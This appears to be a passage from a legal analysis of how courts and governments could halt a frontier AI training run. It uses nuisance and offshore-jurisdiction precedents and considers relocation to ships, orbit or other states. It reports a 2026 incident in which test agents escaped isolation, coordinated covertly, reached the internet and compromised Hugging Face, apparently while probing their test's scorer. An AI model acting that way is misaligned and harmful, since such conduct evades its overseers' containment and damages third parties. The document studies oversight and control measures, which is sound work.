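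In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972), the Supreme Court of Arizona closed a lawful business as a nuisance. Spur ran a cattle feedlot in farmland about 15 miles west of Phoenix, where feedlots had operated since 1956. In 1959 the developer Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby for a retirement town called Sun City. The town and the feedlot both grew until they almost met. By 1967 Spur was feeding up to 30,000 cattle, which produced more than a million pounds of wet manure a day, and Webb complained that flies and smell had made over 1,300 of its lots unfit to sell for housing.

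The court agreed that the feedlot was a public nuisance to the people of southern Sun City, and that Webb's lost sales were a special injury. It upheld a permanent injunction, although it said Spur had to leave "not because of any wrongdoing." Because Webb had brought the residents there and profited from the cheap land, the court ordered Webb to pay Spur a reasonable amount for moving or shutting down. Courts had traditionally either awarded the plaintiff damages or issued an injunction, as Collins explained in a law review article on the case.

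*Spur* offers little support for similar compensation to an AI company whose site a judge closes, because the court limited the remedy to cases where a developer foreseeably brings people to an existing business. In the standard example, the residents were there first. The state could still choose to pay part of the cost, and that offer might make a judge more willing to stop a lawful training run.

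### Harm that has not happened yet

Spur's manure already smelled when Webb sued, but judges are stricter when a plaintiff only expects a nuisance. They usually require the harm to be highly probable, and some require it to be practically certain. In *Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House* (1966), Connecticut's highest court cancelled an injunction against a planned home for parolees because the neighbours' fear of crime was speculative.

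*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is more helpful to a plaintiff. A company was burying chemical waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the approval of environmental regulators. Experts testified that the ground might sink and release the chemicals, or that the chemicals might mix and explode. The state's highest court found a substantial injury highly probable, so it ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. His opinion would be very useful to a plaintiff suing a frontier developer, but no other justice joined it. The trial also took 104 days.

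Uncertainty can also affect the remedy. In the 1970s Reserve Mining was dumping 67,000 tons of waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior every day. A district judge closed the plant in April 1974, but an appeals court suspended his order within days. In 1975 the appeals court held that the danger was real enough to require a change but too uncertain to justify immediate closure, and it gave the company time to switch to disposing of its waste on land. A similar grace period would give the company in the standard example enough time to finish training its model.

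### A nuisance complaint against a training run

Suppose the attorney general of the state where the site stands sues on day 30. The complaint would need to establish four points:

1. The run threatens a right shared by everyone in the state, such as safe access to hospitals, electricity and communications that depend on computers.
2. The harm is probable enough for a court to act before it happens.
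3. The company's own conduct would cause it.
4. Damages afterwards would not repair it.

On the first point, the company would answer that a break-in injures the owner of the computer, who can sue privately. It could cite the Oklahoma Supreme Court, which in 2021 overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend public nuisance law to making and selling lawful products. The attorney general could reply that a training run is an activity on the company's own premises, more like running a feedlot than selling a drug. This reply is good if the danger is that agents will escape during the run, but much weaker if the danger begins when customers use the finished model.

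Probability is the hardest point to prove. There is no accepted method for estimating the chance that a particular training run will cause a disaster, and experts' estimates differ enormously. The company would call its own experts, and under the usual rule the attorney general loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Justice Ryan's sliding scale would help, but it still requires some estimate of the probability.

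The company could raise two objections on causation. The first applies if the harm depends on a criminal misusing the model, because courts often refuse to hold a company responsible when a criminal's act comes between its conduct and the injury. The second is that rivals are training similar models, so stopping one run would leave residents in much the same danger. The attorney general could answer the second objection by citing *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over car emissions although other countries would continue to pollute. But every ton of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whereas it is unclear how much danger one more model adds when several others have similar abilities.

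A plaintiff could more easily show that damages would be inadequate. Money cannot compensate people who die because a hospital's systems fail, and the losses from a large attack could exceed the company's assets. The company would respond that the AI break-ins so far have caused losses that courts routinely measure, such as repair bills and staff time.

Even if a judge accepted all four points, the company could offer a narrower remedy by agreeing to disconnect the cluster from the internet, take away the agents' tools and let an inspector check the work. The attorney general would then need evidence that these measures would fail. A judge might reasonably halt the run until an independent expert confirmed that the containment worked, which could take days or weeks. That order is more plausible than a ban on finishing the model.

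### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), describes the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

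An attorney general would start with much better evidence than Wagner had. Wagner could point to no example of the harm he feared, and billions of years of cosmic rays suggested that it would not occur. In the AI case there is a victim, a technical report from the developer and an independent investigation. Physicists also overwhelmingly thought the collider safe, while more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not claim that any particular run is dangerous, but their support makes the concern hard to dismiss as uninformed.

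A second break-in of the same kind is therefore a credible threat, at least from a developer that has not fixed the weakness. But a past injury does not by itself justify an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would have similar difficulty showing that another break-in was likely, and OpenAI would point to its repairs. A plaintiff could answer that another OpenAI model still reached the internet in September.

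The incidents are weaker evidence against a different company with different safeguards. A developer could also promise not to run hacking tests during the training run. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, but this does not help the company much, since nuisance law does not require bad intentions and the Arizona cattle case involved none.

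The attorney general would have more trouble proving the size of the harm. Compromising one company is far less harmful than a catastrophe, so the attorney general would have to rely on expert inference to connect the two. A judge could find, without contradiction, that another break-in is likely but that mass deaths remain speculative. The likelihood of another break-in would support an order about containment, but probably not one that stopped all training once the containment worked.

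### How often courts stop AI systems

Courts rarely stop AI systems, according to Perez. He studied about 1,400 incidents in a public database of AI harms and kept 1,213 in which AI was central. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
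| Administrative or executive order | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The 41 court orders account for about one in six of the stops and 3 per cent of all the incidents. Of these orders, 28 rested on public-law grounds, such as constitutional or human rights, and 13 on private claims, such as tort and contract. In one of them, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

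The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Two language models classified the incidents and agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases. Perez resolved the rest under rules he had fixed in advance. The database covers only reported harms, so it probably misses many systems that people stopped quietly. It also ends in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

Perez concludes that courts act mostly after harm occurs and are least able to deal with a catastrophe that develops faster than they can respond. A training run lasts for months and its owner can switch it off, so courts have more time to act. But somebody has to know about the run and bring a case, and the company holds most of the evidence.

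Judges can also use injunctions to block an official pause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district judge blocked it, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A developer ordered to pause because of a rival's break-in would make the same argument. The department then withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

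## The artificial islands off Florida and the limits of jurisdiction

In March 1965 a builder named Louis Ray began dredging coral about four and a half miles off the coast near Miami. He wanted to build an island and establish a country on it, the Grand Capri Republic. The site was outside US territorial waters, which then ended three miles from shore, but the federal government sued on 9 April and obtained an injunction twelve days later. The government could rely on its rights over the seabed and on a permit rule from 1899, so it did not have to predict a catastrophe.

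### Two rival countries on a reef

Ray had a competitor, a Bahamian company called Atlantis Development Corporation, which claimed to have discovered the same two reefs, Triumph and Long, and planned to create a country called Atlantis, Isle of Gold. In its papers, the company estimated that the project would cost $250 million, including a mint and a government palace, and that the finished land would be worth $1 billion. A hurricane had washed away three of its buildings in 1963.

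The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls building in navigable waters, told Atlantis that it needed a permit. Ray's company applied for a permit to build a 20-acre resort, and the Corps refused. Ray rented a barge anyway and filled three circular enclosures, each about 50 feet across. In *United States v. Ray* (1965), Judge Charles Fulton ordered a halt because the work was destroying the reef and Ray had defied the Corps.

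After a trial in 1968, Judge Fulton had to decide whether the reefs were islands, as the promoters said. Under international law, a discoverer might claim an island. But an island must stand above the average high tide, and these reefs were under water at high tide. They were therefore part of the continental shelf, the submerged land that slopes away from the coast. Fulton then had to decide what rights the United States had there.

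The government's first claim was trespass, which protects people who own or possess land. Fulton rejected it in 1969 because Congress, in the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, had asserted "jurisdiction, control, and power of disposition" over the seabed but had not claimed ownership. The appeals court agreed in 1970 that the government's interest could not support an ordinary trespass suit.

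Control of the shelf was a better argument, but it succeeded only on appeal. A 1958 treaty gives each coastal country the exclusive right to explore its shelf and exploit its resources. Fulton relied on the treaty to reject the promoters' claims of ownership, but did not accept it as a ground for an injunction. Judge Robert Ainsworth reversed him on this point in *United States of America v. Louis M. Ray* (1970). Ainsworth held that the government could get an injunction without owning or possessing the reefs if it had "an interest to protect or defend". He found that interest in the coral, in safe navigation and in preventing a new country from appearing so close to Florida.

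The permit claim succeeded in both courts. Section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 forbids building in navigable waters without the Army's approval, and the 1953 Act extended this rule to artificial islands and fixed structures on the shelf. Neither Ray nor Atlantis had a permit.

### A rule for piers applied to a new country

Congress wrote section 10 in 1899 for wharves, piers and breakwaters, and probably did not foresee casinos run by private republics. The courts applied it anyway because its words covered what Ray had built, whatever he meant to do there. When Congress revised the shelf law in 1978, its committee report listed "a proposed gambling casino" on reefs among the projects the Corps had regulated.

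That report helped decide a later case about a wind-measurement tower off Massachusetts, *Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound v. United States Department of the Army* (2005). Opponents argued that the Corps could issue permits on the shelf only for structures connected with minerals. Judge Juan Torruella found the statute ambiguous but the report clear, and held that the Corps' authority did not depend on a structure's purpose. The Corps had taken nine months to approve the tower and had attached 16 conditions, including removal within five years.

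A company that built a data centre on the shelf would probably need the same permit, but it could try to reopen the argument because Congress reworded the law in 2021. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy* and the section that follows it, covers all artificial islands, but its clause on installations attached to the seabed still refers to producing resources.

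The Corps can also consider more than shipping. In *Zabel v. Tabb* (1970), the appeals court that had ruled against Ray let the Corps refuse a permit for a trailer park in a Florida bay because filling the bay would harm wildlife. The Corps now weighs a list of public interests that includes safety. Refusing a permit because of what an AI model might do would stretch that list, but officials would at least be using a power they already have.

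Ainsworth's reasoning about the shelf suggests that the Attorney General could ask a federal judge for an injunction to protect a public interest directly, without relying on a permit rule. The government did this in *In re Debs* (1895), when the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railway strike that was blocking the mail. The justices relied on the government's responsibility for the mail and interstate commerce rather than on a particular statute. But the government had recognised legal authority over the mail in 1895 and over the reefs in 1970. It has no comparable authority over computation on private land, so a judge would have to accept a much vaguer interest in national safety.

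### Who gains and loses control when a run moves

Ray needed those particular reefs, whereas a company can train a model wherever it has enough chips and power, and moving changes which officials it has to deal with.

| Destination | Gains control | Loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Another US state | The new state and its local authorities | The old state and its local authorities |
| Federal land | The federal agency that manages the land | The county zoning board |
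| Another country | The host government | US state and local authorities |
| A platform on the US shelf | The Army Corps and the Interior Department | State and local authorities |
| A ship on the high seas | The country whose flag it flies | The coastal state it left |
| Orbit | The federal launch and radio regulators | State and local authorities |

Federal powers apply throughout the country, so a company's move between states does not affect them. The state it leaves probably couldn't forbid it from sending its checkpoint elsewhere, because the Constitution limits a state's power to obstruct interstate commerce.

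County zoning usually does not bind the federal government on its own land, and a private tenant there can often share that protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), about a limestone quarry in a national forest, the Supreme Court assumed that a state could not decide how the land was used, but held that it could still require a permit to limit environmental damage. A data centre on federal land might therefore escape a moratorium like Lordstown's but would still need an air permit.

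In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. As landlord, the department could probably write a limit on training into a developer's lease and later enforce it as a contract, without an AI statute. If it signed a lease without such a limit, it would have little to enforce if it later wanted to stop a training run.

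A foreign government would have its own powers over land, electricity and data, and could pass a law on training. Some hosts would be stricter than Texas, as Ireland and the Netherlands have been about new sites. Others want the investment badly enough to approve it quickly. The federal government could still use export controls to keep the checkpoint from leaving the United States.

### Platforms and ships

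A platform on the continental shelf is outside the adjacent state's territory. ELR's *Ten Taxpayer Citizens Group v. Cape Wind Assocs., LLC* (2004) reports that the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that citizens had brought under Massachusetts law over the same wind-measuring tower. Congress has adopted the adjacent state's laws for structures on the shelf where they are consistent with federal law, but federal officials and courts enforce them.

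If the platform needed a federal lease, for example to generate its own electricity from wind or waves, the Interior Department could suspend work under that lease over a threat of serious harm to life, property or the "human environment". It used this power for the drilling moratorium after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Congress was concerned with hazards such as blowouts and fires, and a company would object that a dangerous model is a different matter. Even so, few general statutes come so close to authorising a temporary stop for safety.

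Ships are harder for coastal authorities to control. A ship within 12 nautical miles of shore is in the coastal country's territorial waters, but on the high seas it is mainly subject to the country where it is registered. If an American developer registered a ship in Panama, for instance, the US Coast Guard would normally need Panama's consent to board it on the high seas. A coastal country also controls the production of energy from water and wind up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, so a wave-powered ship in that zone might still need that country's permission.

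The start-up Panthalassa is preparing a vessel of this kind for the Pacific. It floats freely, which "avoids permitting", according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*. It generates about 30 kilowatts, and the version planned for 2027 should generate 200. The company in the standard example would need 5,000 of the larger vessels. To train a model, they would also have to exchange data constantly, but Panthalassa's vessels communicate by satellite. Panthalassa intends them for inference (running finished models), according to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*.

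Larger designs stay close to land. The Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium has a concept for a 30-megawatt barge moored to a jetty, according to Offshore. Hitachi and the shipping company MOL plan to convert old ships that would remain in port and use connections on land, as Maruccia reported in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*. Port authorities and national regulators would keep control of both, so for now a developer has no practical way to escape that control by moving a one-gigawatt training run to sea.

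### Orbit

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and satellites, approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to one million satellites carrying computers. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes the plan as a way to avoid local zoning and permits. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would take at least 4,000 of them. SpaceX expects to begin launching the satellites in 2028 at the earliest, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

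County and state officials would have authority over the satellites' ground stations but not the satellites themselves, which would still be subject to federal authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, and an American company needs its approval even to launch from another country. The FAA can refuse a launch that would endanger the public or national security. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it and must supervise its private operators.

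The US government's control is weaker once the satellite is in orbit, because the FAA's authority covers launch and re-entry but not what happens between them. The FCC's approval concerns backup and emergency radio links, since the satellites would communicate mainly by laser, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must avoid interfering with other operators, limit debris and have one satellite working by November 2033. The FCC could act if SpaceX broke those conditions, but it would have trouble using them to stop a particular computation on satellites that complied.

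### What follows the developer

A company that moves its computation usually leaves its headquarters, executives and most of its staff where they were, so American courts can still give it orders. Under *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a company can normally face any claim in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim must relate to what the company did there.

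A judge with authority over a company can control what it does elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), a man from San Antonio was making watches in Mexico and stamping them with Bulova's name. The Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could order him to stop. An injunction also binds a company's officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps the company disobey. If a judge prohibited a company from continuing a training run, its executives would risk fines or jail if they sent the checkpoint to a foreign subsidiary.

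Leaving the country may not protect an American executive either. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines totalling $60,000 against an American living in France who had ignored summonses to testify in an oil-corruption case. Congress had authorised the summonses, and as a citizen he was still bound by American law. The court could collect the money from his property in the United States.

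These cases establish a court's power over people, but the court also needs a law that covers their conduct. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court said that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. State law has limits too. California could sue a San Francisco company over a training run in Texas, but its case would be stronger if it targeted what the staff did in California, such as starting the run or adjusting it remotely.

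The federal government keeps some control over the company's chips abroad, because they may need American export licences. The company's engineers can move more easily. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett warns that researchers could undermine restrictions by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate, although relatively few people can advance the most capable models, and governments might notice if many of them left. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, but this point does not depend on supporting one.

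### How quickly a run could move

The company could send a 20-terabyte model checkpoint over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, and could copy the training data in advance. Finding enough chips at the destination would be harder. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 processors, and notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

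If the company already owned a similar cluster, it could probably resume within days by taking the machines from customers or other research. Most developers would have to accept fewer chips. The last 70 days of the standard run would take 280 days on a quarter of the original computing power. Switching to a different make of chip could add weeks of software work.

Building a replacement takes longer. In 2024 xAI said it had installed 100,000 processors in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. That was exceptionally fast, and the site used much less than a gigawatt of power. A stop at one site could therefore delay a company by a few days to more than a year, depending mostly on what other computing capacity it owned.

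A company can prepare by spreading the run over several sites from the start. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was connecting sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models. If a run used two equal sites and Georgia closed one on day 30, the other could finish the remaining work in about 140 days. The company would have more local authorities to satisfy, but none of them could stop the whole run by closing a building.

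Training across many small sites is much less advanced. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines on three continents, but used only about a hundred processors at a time. Barnett treats large-scale training of this kind as a future danger, because developers might use clusters too small for officials to monitor. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. He concedes that a competent developer might hide such transfers.

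If a training run moved, officials would first have to find it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), judged that governments could track chip shipments through manufacturers and inspect data centres with existing technology. They gave a low readiness rating to chips that securely report their own location. Power lines and cooling equipment make a gigawatt site hard to hide, but officials would need access to its records to confirm that the run had resumed there.
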